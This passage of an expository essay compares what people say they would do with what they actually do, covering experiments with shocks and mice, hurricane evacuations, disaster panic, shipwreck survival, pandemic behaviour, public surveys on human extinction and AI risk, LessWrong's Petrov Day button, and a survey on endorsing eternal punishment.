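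The orphans were on another continent, while the mice were in the room. But the mouse experiment produced more sacrifices when it was real, the opposite of what we would expect if people find it harder to hurt someone nearby. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* tested the effect of distance more directly by varying how close participants were to the people they might shock. In the close version, choosing the third person meant going over to them, making eye contact and pressing a button on their shoulder. Distance made no significant difference. However, Kara-Yakoubian (2026), in *Physical distance shapes moral choices in sacrificial dilemmas*, reports research finding that people are less willing to sacrifice someone who feels physically close, so closeness may matter more in some kinds of dilemma than in others.

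FeldmanHall and colleagues also compared two imagined versions that differed only in whether participants met the other person and felt a sample shock. Surprisingly, those who did kept more money. The sample may have reassured them, since people in the real version rated its pain at only about 3 out of 10. Participants had either both experiences or neither, so we can't tell which one mattered.

Emotion is another possible explanation. Colman and colleagues suggest that people who are calm overestimate how bad they will feel about causing harm, and so say they would refuse. This fits the results with the mice and the paid shocks. But a well-known theory in moral psychology holds that people refuse to sacrifice someone out of emotion and choose to sacrifice them out of calculation, which implies that the sight of real mice should have led to more refusals. Bostyn and colleagues measured empathy,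 psychopathy and enjoyment of hard thinking, and none predicted who pressed the real button. They also suggest that people answer hypothetical questions partly to look virtuous, but students could look just as virtuous by promising to save the five as by refusing to hurt the one.

Authority explains a lot in Milgram's experiments, where he tested its effect by changing who gave the orders and how. When the experimenter left the room and gave instructions by telephone, only about a fifth of participants went to 450 volts. Authority is a poor explanation for the students' choices in the mouse experiment, because the researchers told them that they should choose freely and that the study was not about obedience.

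Measurement error can't easily explain why the averages moved in different directions, but it could hide a link between answers and acts. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a 2024 review, calls the evidence on prediction "rather mixed" and notes that many studies measured both the answer and the behaviour only once. A standard formula shows how much this matters:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of answers × reliability of acts)

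Reliability runs from 0 to 1 and measures how free a score is from random error. The students' ratings of the ten dilemmas had a reliability of 0.86. If a single button press had a reliability of only 0.3, a true correlation of 0.5 between the ratings and the button press would appear as about 0.25. Nobody knows the actual reliability of a button press. Researchers usually estimate reliability by asking people twice, but in the experiment with human victims, the first round of shocks changed what people thought was fair in the second.

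## Do people act in disasters as they say they would?

Hurricanes threaten the same coasts year after year, so researchers can ask residents whether they would evacuate, wait for a storm, and find out who left. Residents can die if they choose wrongly, so the stakes are far higher than in an experiment.

### Who leaves before a hurricane

*Who Leaves and Who Stays?* (Huang, Lindell and Prater, 2016) pooled 38 studies of how people responded to real hurricane warnings and 11 of how people expected to respond to imagined ones. Of the 17 factors it compared, 10 had similar effects in both kinds of study. An earlier version of the analysis, in Huang's *Households' Evacuation Decision in Response to Hurricanes Katrina and Rita* (2014), shows some of the differences. The figures are average correlations with leaving, so 0 means no link.

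| Factor | Real storms | Imagined storms |
|---|---|---|
| Official warning | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| Living in a risk area | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Expecting flood damage | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Expecting wind damage | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| Owning one's home | −0.10 | 0.06 |
| Strength of the storm | 0.07 | 0.31 |

People imagining a storm seem to give more weight to its strength than to what officials tell them, while people in real storms seem to give more weight to officials. Some of this difference may come from study design, since a survey can describe a weak hurricane to one person and a catastrophic one to another, but everyone in a study of one real hurricane faced the same storm. Officials also tend to order evacuations in the most dangerous places, so part of the 0.36 may reflect the danger rather than the order.

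To find out whether people do what they say, researchers have to ask people what they would do in a disaster and then follow the same people through one. Even if both kinds of study agreed perfectly about these factors, the number of people who said they would leave could differ from the number who left. For example, living near the water could matter equally in both while twice as many people said they would leave as did.

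### Following the same households

Very few studies have compared what people say they would do in a disaster with what they later do. *Evacuation from Natural Disasters* (Thompson, Garfin and Silver, 2017) reviewed 83 papers and found only one that did. That study, by Kang, Lindell and Prater, compared what Gulf coast residents had expected to do with what they did when Hurricane Lili struck in 2002. In all, 68% acted as they had expected, which the review breaks down as 65% of evacuees and 80% of non-evacuees.

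It is hard to tell how good 68% accuracy is, because "evacuees" could mean either people who left or people who had said they would. The two percentages average to 68% only if evacuees were about four fifths of the sample. If evacuees were the people who left, guessing that everybody would leave would have been right about 80% of the time, more often than the residents' own predictions. If they were the people who had said they would leave, only about 56% of the sample left, and the residents' predictions were right 12 percentage points more often than that guess.

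Past behaviour predicted what people did about as well as their stated intentions. Another study in the review found that 70% of people made the same choice before Hurricane Katrina in 2005 as they had before Hurricane Ivan the year before. The storms and samples differ too much for us to say which predicts better.

Whitehead (2003), in *Environmental Risk and Averting Behavior*, also followed the same households over time, on the North Carolina coast, but compared averages. In January 1999, interviewers described a hurricane to residents and asked whether they would leave. After two hurricanes came that year, they interviewed 565 of the same people again. Based on the first answers, Whitehead's model predicted that 22% would leave for a storm as weak as Hurricane Dennis, but 14% left. The prediction was nearly 60% too high, similar to the typical overstatement in experiments with money.

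Hurricane Floyd weakened as it approached, having been a category 4 storm on a scale of 1 to 5. The model predicted that 31% would leave for a category 3 storm and about 48% for a category 4, and 34% left. The prediction was therefore either slightly too low or far too high, depending on which storm people thought was coming. A correction for hypothetical bias almost removed the error for Dennis, but it also lowered the category 3 forecast for Floyd to about 25%. Whitehead admits that it is easier to find a good correction when you already know what people did, which was also the problem with the certainty cut-off in the Thai dental study.

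Thompson, Holman and Silver (2019), in *Media Coverage, Forecasted Posttraumatic Stress Symptoms, and Psychological Responses*, report a larger survey taken as Hurricane Irma approached Florida in September 2017. They questioned 1,637 Floridians around the time of landfall and 1,478 of them again about a month later. The comparison covered feelings rather than evacuation. People first predicted, on a scale from 1 to 5, how often they would have symptoms of post-traumatic stress a week or two later. The average prediction was 1.84, and the average they later reported was 1.49.

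People expected to feel worse than they did, but those who expected more distress tended to feel more. The correlation was 0.50, which is high for a forecast of this kind. The gap between average expected and actual distress is harder to interpret, because Hurricane Irma weakened before it reached the mainland and some of the distress may have faded before the second survey.

People who sincerely say they would leave if ordered may stay home simply because they don't know about the order. Dambroski's *Evacuation decision-making* reports a preliminary analysis of the same survey, in which fewer than a third of the people in mandatory evacuation zones seemed to have understood their status correctly, and almost half of those who left lived outside such zones.

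### Orders, neighbours, traffic and money

Even people who know about an evacuation order don't always leave. *Evacuation During Hurricane Sandy* (Brown, Parton and colleagues, 2016) reports that only a small proportion of people complied when New York City ordered everyone out of its lowest-lying zone before the 2012 hurricane. The kind of warning also affects what people say they would do. *Factors Affecting Hurricane Evacuation Intentions* (Lazo, Bostrom and colleagues, 2015), a survey in Florida and Texas, found that older people were more willing than younger ones to leave after seeing a forecast, but less willing after an order.

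Neighbours matter almost as much as officials in decisions to evacuate. In the eight studies of real storms that measured it, seeing others leave had an average correlation of 0.32 with leaving. None of the hypothetical studies in Huang's analysis measured it, and people answering questions about an imagined storm can't see whether their neighbours have left. They may still know that they would want to see what their neighbours did. In a survey of 816 Floridians reported in *Testing the theory of planned behavior in predicting evacuation intentions during storms* (Abukhalaf and Naser, 2026), social pressure was the strongest predictor of whether people intended to make an evacuation plan.

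*Can nudges save lives?* (Ohtake, 2021) gives an extreme example of people preparing to evacuate and then staying. After a landslide killed 75 people in Hiroshima Prefecture in 2014, the government taught residents how to escape the next one. By 2018, 57.2% had checked their shelters and routes, up from 13.2% three years earlier. But when heavy rain came that year, 0.74% evacuated. Checking a shelter doesn't mean planning to go there, and many residents may have been safe at home, so the gap between what people planned and what they did was smaller than these figures suggest. Ohtake still thinks some people meant to leave when the warning came but put it off, because the trouble of leaving was certain and immediate, while a landslide was only a later possibility. People can also stay because each is waiting for the others to leave.

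Ohtake and colleagues then tested different messages. More people said they would evacuate when told that others would follow them and that leaving could therefore save lives. This result is encouraging only if these intentions lead to action more often than the earlier preparations did.

People can also have good reasons to change their minds. As Hurricane Rita approached Texas in 2005, so many people fled the Houston area that traffic stopped, and drivers ran out of fuel and water in the heat. Public Health Watch (2026) puts the deaths in the evacuation at 107, compared with six Texans killed by the storm itself. A person who had said they would leave, but stayed after seeing the roads, still wanted to be safe.

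Surprisingly, Huang found no significant link between evacuating and worries about traffic or expense. But only four studies of real storms had measured worries about traffic, and only two had measured worries about expense. People who are about to drive away may also worry about traffic more than those who are staying. Studies more consistently find that households with pets leave less often, partly because many shelters and hotels won't take animals. Other obstacles are impossible to foresee. In 2019, Floridians could not have predicted that a virus would make them afraid of shelters. *Individual hurricane evacuation intentions during the COVID-19 pandemic* found that people who worried more about the consequences of infection were less inclined to leave for Hurricane Eta in 2020.

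### The question of panic

Many people expect others to panic in a disaster and think only of themselves, and some expect to be ruthless too. In *Municipal Risk Communication and Public Trust*, a survey about emergencies such as fires and floods, 39.5% of respondents said they would be likely to try to get supplies "at any cost", even if the shops had run out.

The American sociologist Enrico Quarantelli spent half a century looking for panic in disasters. In the 1950s he defined it as flight in which people lose control of themselves and ignore everyone else, and argued that it needs special conditions, such as a belief that the only way out is closing. He and his colleagues at the Disaster Research Center, which he helped found in 1963, studied hundreds of disasters. They found so little panic that he eventually doubted whether the concept was useful. Frightened people usually looked for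 their families, warned one another and left in groups.

The British psychologist John Drury and his colleagues have tried to explain why strangers, too, help one another. They interviewed 21 survivors of 11 emergencies, including the 1989 crush at Hillsborough football stadium, and collected accounts from survivors of the 2005 London bombings. Many described sharing water, comforting the injured or waiting their turn, and descriptions of selfishness were rare. Drury argues that shared danger leads strangers in a crowd to see themselves as members of one group, and so to help one another.

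This evidence comes mostly from survivors who agreed to talk. Someone who climbed over others to get out is less likely to volunteer for an interview, or to mention it in one. Quarantelli's definition of panic is also narrow, and behavior that falls outside it can still be deadly. In 2003, a fire at the Station nightclub in Rhode Island killed 100 people, many of them in or behind a pile of bodies at the main door. Sociologists can reasonably say that this was not panic, because running for the nearest known exit was sensible for each person, but it was disastrous when so many people did it at once.

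If Drury is right, people may also treat each other much worse when they don't see themselves as sharing a danger. After Hurricane Katrina, police officers in New Orleans shot six unarmed people on the Danziger Bridge, killing two. By then, exaggerated reports of looting had spread and the mayor had moved police from rescue work to law enforcement. A wrong prediction about how selfish people will be can therefore also lead to deaths.

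### Women and children first

Shipwrecks are a harsher test of how people treat each other, because the lifeboats may not have room for everyone. The survival records also don't depend on anyone's memory. The economists Bruno Frey, David Savage and Benno Torgler compared the *Titanic*, which sank in 1912, with the *Lusitania*, which a German submarine torpedoed in 1915. The custom was for women and children to go first. About three quarters of the women on the *Titanic* survived, compared with about a fifth of the men. Women had no clear advantage on the *Lusitania*, where people between 16 and 35 were the most likely to survive.

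Frey and his colleagues suggest that the difference was due to time. The *Titanic* took two hours and 40 minutes to sink, long enough for people to remember how they were supposed to behave, whereas the *Lusitania* sank in 18 minutes. But two ships are too few to confirm this explanation. The *Lusitania* also tilted so steeply that the crew could launch few of its boats, and fit young people are more likely to survive in cold water even if everybody behaves well.

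Mikael Elinder and Oscar Erixson later collected records of more than 15,000 people in 18 sinkings between 1852 and 2011. The *Titanic* was an exception. Women survived more often than men in only two of the wrecks, and in those other than the *Titanic* and *Lusitania* they survived about half as often. Children had the lowest survival rate, and crew members survived more often than passengers. The records showed no sign that a slower sinking helped women, but a captain's order to put women and children into the boats first did seem to help.

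The records show who survived, but not who acted selfishly. Men could have survived more often without pushing anyone aside, because they were stronger, swam better or weren't wearing long skirts, and the crew had the advantage of knowing the ship. Nobody asked these passengers beforehand what they would do, so we can compare the records only with a custom, not with individual promises. Still, anyone who inferred from the custom that women would usually survive would have been badly wrong. The *Titanic* result also depended on officers who controlled the boats, so it is evidence of obedience as much as of chivalry.

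### Thirty-eight minutes in Hawaii

On the morning of 13 January 2018, people across Hawaii received an official phone alert that a ballistic missile was coming, that they should take shelter and that this was not a drill. A state employee had sent it by mistake. Officials corrected it on social media within minutes but took 38 minutes to send a correction to phones. North Korea had been testing missiles, and the state had recently told residents that they might have only 12 to 15 minutes between a warning and an explosion, so many people had good reason to think they were about to die.

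Most of what people did during the alert was ordinary. They phoned or texted their families, looked for confirmation, filled bathtubs with water or gathered in rooms without windows. Some drove fast to reach their children, and a widely shared video showed a child being lowered into a storm drain. Researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention analysed about 14,500 tweets sent during the alert and in the 38 minutes after it. While it lasted, people mainly tried to understand the alert, check it and pass it on, and many expressed fear. Afterwards they were angry and complained that they hadn't known what to do.

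There was no wave of looting or violence, which fits Quarantelli's findings, though 38 minutes on a Saturday morning left little time for either. Tweets and later surveys also overrepresent people with something to tell, and miss those who slept through the alert or decided it was a mistake. Nobody seems to have asked the same residents beforehand what they would do if they had fifteen minutes to live. They also had little to decide beyond whether to take shelter or call someone, since any decision about war belonged to people in command.

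### Promises before and during a pandemic

Before COVID-19, planners feared that hospital staff would stay home in a pandemic. In a survey of more than 6,000 health workers in and around New York City, published in 2005, 48% said they would be willing to come to work during an outbreak of SARS, a deadlier disease caused by a related virus. Nearly half of the public health workers in a Maryland survey said they probably wouldn't report for duty in an influenza pandemic.

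If we treat the surveys as forecasts, far more health workers kept working in 2020 than had said they would. In England's National Health Service, sickness absence reached 6.2% in April, the highest on record, compared with about 4% a year earlier, but much of the increase was due to genuine illness. In New York, tens of thousands of people, many of them retired, offered to help, though hospitals called on only some of them.

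Several things could explain this besides courage. COVID-19 was much less likely than SARS to kill a healthy person of working age, and people who refused to work could lose their jobs. Absence figures also leave out people who resigned. Still, the direction of the error is surprising, since people in surveys usually promise more than they deliver. Perhaps it is harder to let down colleagues who are already on the ward than to refuse a hypothetical duty.

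People also seem to isolate less in a pandemic than they say they would. In a 2006 survey by Robert Blendon and colleagues, 94% of American adults said they would stay at home for seven to ten days if they caught pandemic influenza. When Louise Smith and colleagues surveyed people in the United Kingdom during the first year of COVID-19, only about 43% of those with symptoms said they had fully isolated themselves. The surveys covered different countries and diseases, so the difference between these figures is not an exact measure of how many people failed to do what they said they would. People who were short of money or had a child to look after were less likely to isolate, much as a lack of transport or the need to care for pets keeps people from fleeing a hurricane.

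Vaccination gives a better test because the health research organisation KFF surveyed the same people twice. In January 2021, it asked American adults whether they planned to get a COVID-19 vaccine, and in June it asked whether they had. By then, 92% of those who had planned to get vaccinated as soon as possible had done so, compared with 54% of those who had wanted to wait and see and 24% of those who had said "definitely not" or only if required. Vaccination was self-reported, but individuals' stated plans predicted their behaviour much better than in the dental study.

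The vaccine was free, most people could get it within months, and they heard about it every day. The intention was specific and there were few obstacles, so people could easily do what they had said they would.

### From a storm to extinction

A question about extinction has almost none of these advantages. Nobody has a plan for extinction, and a respondent can't imagine the orders, the neighbours or the obstacles. So we should expect answers about extinction to predict behaviour less well than answers about vaccines, and probably less well than answers about hurricanes.

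The acts also differ in whom they benefit. A family that drives inland mostly protects itself, and its own decision largely determines whether it is there when the water arrives. Preventing extinction would mostly benefit other people, including people not yet born, and one person's effort would rarely decide the outcome. A voter who pressed blue in a real version of the button poll would risk their life for strangers, which hardly anyone in these studies had to do. Survivors of the London bombings did help strangers, but they could see and hear the people they helped.

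In every case here, there was also a world outside the disaster. Rescuers came from the next state, and people could rebuild and do better in the next storm. We don't know whether people would be as calm and helpful if they thought nobody anywhere would survive. The residents of Hawaii came closest to believing this, but they still had relatives on the mainland to call.

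## What people say about human extinction, and what they give up to prevent it

Researchers can compare what people say about hurricanes with what they do when one comes. For extinction, they have had to rely on surveys, small experiments and the few cases in which people give up something to reduce a risk.

### Parfit's three outcomes

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war, even though going from peace to the first war adds 99 times as many deaths as going from the first war to the second. His reason was that survivors of the first war could rebuild and have descendants for a very long time. He expected most people to disagree.

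Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, put a version of the question to about 2,500 people in Britain and the United States. They replaced the war with an unspecified catastrophe and lowered the death toll from 99% to 80% to make recovery more plausible. Participants who ranked the outcomes in the expected order then said which difference was greater: the one between no catastrophe and 80% dying, or the one between 80% dying and everyone dying. Schubert and colleagues say that people who choose the second difference find extinction "uniquely bad".

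Parfit was right about most people. The table shows how many found extinction uniquely bad in the basic version and in four variations.

| What people read | British public | US public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic question | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% | – |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | – |
| Reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | – |
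| Survivors' descendants have a very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Every variation raised the share significantly, except sterilisation in the American sample. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people answering the basic question think mainly about the victims, and that 80% of humanity dying is already close to the worst they can picture.

### Confusion, reflection or suggestion

Confusion can't be the main explanation, though comparing two differences is awkward and some participants may have misunderstood the task. The zebra question was just as awkward, and nearly twice as many people gave Parfit's answer to it.

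The version with a very good future changes the facts, so it doesn't correct a mistake. In the basic version, people have to guess whether the survivors would recover and what life would then be like. In a separate study of 183 Americans, the average participant expected the future to be roughly as good as the present, and those who expected a better one tended to judge extinction to be worse (correlation 0.51). It is sensible to judge extinction to be worse when told that more would be lost.

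The reminder is harder to interpret. It included the words "please remember to consider the long-term consequences" and an explanation that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe but not the larger one. Participants could easily guess which answer this favoured. No version had an equally long reminder about the people who would die, though such a reminder might have pushed answers the other way.

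There is some evidence that more reflective people are more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. Each extra point on a short test of resisting tempting wrong answers was associated with odds of holding this view about 1.6 times as high in Britain and 1.2 times as high in the United States. But the test also measures skill with numbers, and Schubert and colleagues only suggest that more careful thought might lead people to Parfit's view.

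Even after the reminder, half of the British participants and 61% of the Americans disagreed with Parfit. Someone who cares about people who will suffer and die, but sees no loss in happy people never being born, could think about it for years and still disagree with him. An AI would therefore be wrong to treat the answers people gave after the reminder as everyone's idealised preference, because a reminder doesn't show what they would think after reflection. A better test would give people the strongest arguments on both sides and ask them again a month later.

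### How likely, and how important

*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China. The median American put the probability of extinction this century at 5% and the median Chinese participant at 15%, though the difference could be due to chance. The researchers also asked how likely extinction would have to be before preventing it should be society's very highest priority, and the median answers were 30% in the United States and 40% in China.

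People still wanted the world to spend far more on preventing extinction. The median American thought it spends 2% of its income on this and should spend 11%. The world spends about 2.5% of its income on all its armed forces, so few people can have meant 11% as a serious budget.

When asked about extinction alone, 63% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority of governments and society. But when another sample ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, ahead of transport and car crashes but behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

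Part of this ranking makes sense if one counts only expected deaths. A 5% chance of losing 8 billion people is 400 million expected deaths, or about 4 million a year over a century. Road crashes kill over a million people a year worldwide, and disease kills tens of millions, so someone counting this way could reasonably rank extinction above car crashes and below healthcare. Ranking law and order above extinction would be harder to justify this way, and anyone who agrees with Parfit would reject the method altogether.

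Coleman and colleagues tried to change people's priorities in two experiments. In one, some participants first considered a risk to a city of one million. This lowered the median probability of extinction at which they would make it the top priority from 20% to 9.5%, but didn't change how they would divide resources between extinction and other issues. In the other, some participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of a disaster by its size. The training didn't change their priorities, although their median estimate of the risk of extinction was 5%, compared with 12% among people without the training.

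However, the priorities were not stable. On a scale from −3 (strongly favour other issues) to +3 (strongly favour preventing extinction), people who received neither the training nor the comparison averaged +0.54 in the first experiment and −0.68 in the second, although both samples were American and the experiments were two months apart. Small changes in how the researchers set up the question may have mattered more than the training or the comparison.

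### What a change of wording does

The 5% estimate may not be reliable. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, an online survey of 395 Americans in 2018, also found a median of 5% for the next 100 years, but in both studies people typed in a percentage. In 2017 Spencer Greenberg gave people a list of 18 options, six of them below 1%, and asked about the next 50 years. Two samples of over 200 people, with identical wording, gave medians of 1% and 0.00001%, which differ by a factor of 100,000.

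People give much gloomier answers when the question is broader than extinction. Truthdig's *The Bright Side of Extinction* cites a survey in four countries in which 54% of people put the chance of "our way of life ending" within 100 years at 50% or more, while 24% put the chance of humanity being wiped out that high. *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive* reports that a third of Americans believe the world will end in their lifetime, though some may be thinking of a religious event.

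People seem unaware of how tentative these estimates are. In the 2018 survey, the most common confidence rating was 100 out of 100, yet 49 people volunteered that they rarely or never think about extinction.

Answers about AI are at least as sensitive to wording. Elsey and Moss (2024), in *British public perception of existential risks*, mention an earlier American survey in which the median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 15%, three times the 5% that Coleman and colleagues' American participants gave for all causes combined. In a Yahoo News poll that YouGov ran in October 2025, 53% of Americans thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). But Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* (2025) reports that 61% also thought it likely that AI would never surpass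 human intelligence, so at least 14% must have called both likely. Both could be true, but some people probably call any plausible-sounding prediction likely.

In another poll, far fewer people called extinction likely. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought AI was likely to cause it. People express concern more readily than they predict extinction. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival.

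Some changes in people's answers reflect events or politics rather than wording. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 61% of liberals were concerned in 2026, up from 42% in 2023, while concern among conservatives hardly changed, from 45% to 44%. Liberals may have paid more attention to recent warnings. Worry about AI may also be becoming a sign of political identity, in which case more people will answer to express that identity.

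A few attitudes are consistent across surveys. Between 66% and 78% of people say extinction would be bad, depending on the sample and the answer options. People also want governments to do more to prevent it. In the 2018 survey, the median person rated the government's current priority at 2.5 out of 10 and thought it should be 6.2.

People's ranking of the causes is fairly stable too. Elsey and Moss asked about 1,450 British adults to name three likely causes of extinction without giving them a list. Climate change came first (58%), followed by nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction (42%) and pandemics (37%). Only 9% mentioned AI. An earlier British poll that offered a list had the same three causes at the top, although nuclear war came first, and 17% chose AI. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) again found nuclear war, climate change and pandemics at the top in the United States.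 An AI could therefore learn something from these surveys about which dangers worry people most, but should put little trust in any particular percentage.

### People who would welcome extinction

In each of Coleman and colleagues' three surveys, a small group said that human extinction within the next century would be good. They made up 6.5% (about 12 people) and 6.8% (about 17) of the two American samples and 9.1% (about 13) of the Chinese sample. Another 21% to 27% said it would be neither good nor bad.

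With groups this small, a few jokes or careless clicks could account for much of the result. Of those who were serious, some may think humans do more harm than good to other animals, while others may believe life contains more suffering than happiness. People can also think an outcome would be good without being willing to kill anyone to bring it about.

Schubert and colleagues left out people who did not rank no catastrophe as the best outcome and everyone dying as the worst. This group included 34 of the 99 Oxford students who got the basic question. Some may have thought that dying quickly was better than living in the aftermath, but others may have read the scale backwards.

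No large survey seems to have asked a representative sample whether they would end humanity if they could. *Thought experiment given a button to terminate all humanity*, an informal poll on the forum LessWrong, recorded two votes for and three against, too few to tell us anything. In Slate Star Codex's *Survey Results* (2016), 1,090 self-selected blog readers considered choices such as dying painlessly now or working 16 hours a day at McDonald's for the rest of their lives. They disagreed widely, and their answers to one question only weakly predicted their answers to the others. They had to choose selfishly, so we can't infer how they would decide for humanity.

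### Acts that cost something

Most people who fear extinction don't appear to do much about it. In Jain's poll, only 6% of voters put AI among their two most important issues. About 2% of voters did so and also thought AI was likely to cause extinction, while 25% thought it was likely to cause extinction but didn't put it in their top two. Voters who expected extinction were hardly more likely to prioritise AI than other voters (roughly 7% compared with 5%). In the Yahoo poll, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

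The figures don't show that these voters "don't care", as Jain's title claims. One person who stops using a chatbot gives up something useful and has almost no effect on whether AI destroys humanity.

Donations raise the same problem. Suppose a $1 billion programme would cut the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. If the benefit is proportional to the money, a gift of $100 cuts it by 1 in 10 billion. For someone who values their own life at $10 million and cares only about themselves, that is worth a tenth of a cent, so they could be terrified of extinction and still keep the $100. But across 8 billion people the gift saves 0.8 lives in expectation, so anyone who cares much about strangers should find it a bargain.

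People might also hope that others will pay, or doubt that the programme works. To tell these reasons apart, researchers could ask people to vote on a tax that everyone would have to pay:

| Reason for not giving | Vote on the tax | What might change the person's mind |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction doesn't worry them much | No | Coming to see it as worse or more likely |
| Their own gift is too small to matter | Yes | A target that their gift would complete |
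| They hope others will pay | Yes | Others giving only if they do |
| They doubt the money would help | No | Evidence that the programme works |

Coleman and colleagues' results point towards the second reason. In their surveys, 92% of Americans thought humanity could do something to reduce the risk at least slightly. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated governments' ability to reduce it meaningfully at 5.8 and ordinary citizens' ability at 3.0. Coleman and colleagues add that people may think prevention is possible in principle but doubt that anyone knows which measures would work.

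Experts can have the same doubt. The MacArthur Foundation, once a leading private funder of work on nuclear risk, decided in 2021 to leave the field after an evaluation found no clear path to its programme's main goal. The decision does not mean that the foundation had stopped caring about nuclear war.

Quinnipiac found 86% support for independent safety standards for AI companies, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Respondents give up nothing by answering policy polls like these, so the results don't provide the test in the table or show how much income or convenience people would sacrifice.

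Votes about nuclear weapons come somewhat closer to showing what people would give up. In 1982, ten American states voted on measures calling for a freeze on nuclear arsenals, and nine approved them. The measures were advisory, so voters gave up almost nothing by supporting them. Two years later, all nine states voted to re-elect Ronald Reagan, who opposed the freeze, over Walter Mondale, who supported it. Voters had many other reasons to prefer Reagan, and some believed that a strong arsenal made war less likely. But the freeze evidently didn't matter enough to them to decide a presidential election.

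Experiments with real money can separate the motives better, although no one's life is at risk. In a 2008 study, Manfred Milinski and colleagues gave students €40 each and put them in groups of six. If a group paid €120 into a shared fund over ten rounds, its members kept what they had left. If the group fell short, they risked losing all of it.

Five of ten groups reached the target when the chance of loss was 90%, one of ten did when it was 50%, and none did when it was 10%. A student who paid a fair share of €20 was sure to keep the other €20 if the group reached the target. In a group that paid nothing, each student would keep an average of €36 when the chance of loss was 10%, but only €4 when it was 90%. Paying nothing was therefore the better choice at 10%. At 90%, the students had good reason to worry, so the failures are better explained by students waiting for one another to pay.

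Oliver Hauser and colleagues (2014) studied sacrifices for future people. Groups of five took money from a shared pool, which refilled for the next group only if they took no more than half. When people decided individually, they almost always destroyed the pool, mainly because a minority took far more than their share. When each group voted and everyone had to take the median amount, the pool usually survived. The voters gave up real money for strangers in later groups. Someone who saw only the ruined pools might have concluded that most people didn't care about those strangers.

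Schubert and colleagues also looked for a link between people's answers and their actions. They recruited 71 people, mostly through a newsletter and social media groups, who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. In the basic question, 24 of the 28 who gave the expected ranking found extinction uniquely bad, a much higher share than in the general public. But the researchers selected these people for their stated priorities, without requiring that they had given anything up for the cause. Many had probably also read Parfit's argument.

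### The Petrov Day button

In September 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a warning of five incoming American missiles was a false alarm. LessWrong, a forum about rationality and the risks of AI, marks the anniversary by giving some users the power to take down its front page for up to a day and asking them not to use it.

| Year | Who had the power | Did the front page stay up? |
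|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 125 chosen users | Yes |
| 2020 | 270 chosen users | No |
| 2021 | 200 people on LessWrong and a partner forum | Yes, on both sites |
| 2022 | Anyone with enough reputation points | No, it went down twice |

Anyone could press the button in 2019, but it did nothing without a valid code. According to *Follow-Up to Petrov Day, 2019* (2019), 102 logged-in users pressed it and 18 entered a code, though none of the 18 had received a valid one. Several of them entered a code before finding out what the button was for.

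The 2020 launch resulted from a trick. Comments under *Honoring Petrov Day on LessWrong, in 2020* (Pace, 2020) describe how someone posing as an administrator told a user that the page would go down unless enough people entered their codes. The user entered their code about seven minutes later, and afterwards said that the whole thing had seemed like a bit of fun. The user had not meant to take the page down, so the launch doesn't reveal a wish to destroy anything.

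In 2022 the organisers made launches anonymous and gradually lowered the number of reputation points needed. *Petrov Day Retrospective 2022* reports that a software error first let a user with no points launch. The organisers restored the page, and it stayed up until the requirement had fallen to 200 points and 1,504 users could launch. In a poll, users were overwhelmingly against pressing the button.

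The poll and the launch are compatible. If each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of pressing the button, independently of the others, the page has a 76% chance of staying up with 270 people but only 22% with 1,504. Any one person can take down the page on Petrov Day, whereas one person almost never changes the result of the red and blue button vote, so on Petrov Day the average attitude matters much less than the most extreme one. Because the launches were anonymous, nobody can check whether the people who pressed had told the pollster they wouldn't.

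Restraint is also hard to interpret. In 2022, 335 users with more than 300 points visited the site, and the page stayed up while the requirement was at that level. But some of them never opened the front page, and others could have been waiting for a lower requirement, when they would be harder to identify. In earlier years the organisers had promised to name anyone who succeeded, so users may have held back to protect their reputations. A critic quoted in *Petrov Day Retrospective 2021* points out that Petrov faced sanctions for refusing to act, whereas LessWrong threatened to shame people for acting.

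Above all, the stakes were tiny and reversible. One user remarked that they would hardly notice if the site were down for a day. Participants also had little to gain by pressing the button, although one code holder in 2019 considered selling the power to launch and using the money for something good, until others objected. In 2024 the organisers gave some players a reason to launch. But *2024 Petrov Day Retrospective* explains that they also limited the damage to the 300 or so people who had agreed to take part.

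## What people say about extreme punishment, and how they punish

We can compare what people say about punishment with what they do more easily than we can for extinction, because courts punish people every day and experimenters can let volunteers pay to punish a cheat. But no court imposes anything like the worst punishments that people endorse in surveys.

### A survey about creating hell

The main evidence on those endorsements is the six-country survey in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*. Althaus and Harris questioned 3,082 adults but kept only the 1,084 who passed two attention checks, said they had answered completely honestly, gave a plausible age and didn't give badly contradictory percentages.

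Participants rated their agreement, from 1 to 7, with the statement that if there were no hell, "we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever". They also said how long the most evil people should feel unbearable pain, choosing from 11 options between "not at all" and "forever", and used a slider to mark the percentage of all people they thought deserved unbearable pain forever. The combined measure counts someone only if they rated the statement about hell 5 or higher, chose "forever" and marked at least 1%.

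The researchers also calculated the measure with two other statements in place of the one about hell:

| Statement | US, UK and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| We should create hell if there isn't one | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| The world should have a system that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever | 8–11% | 19–24% |
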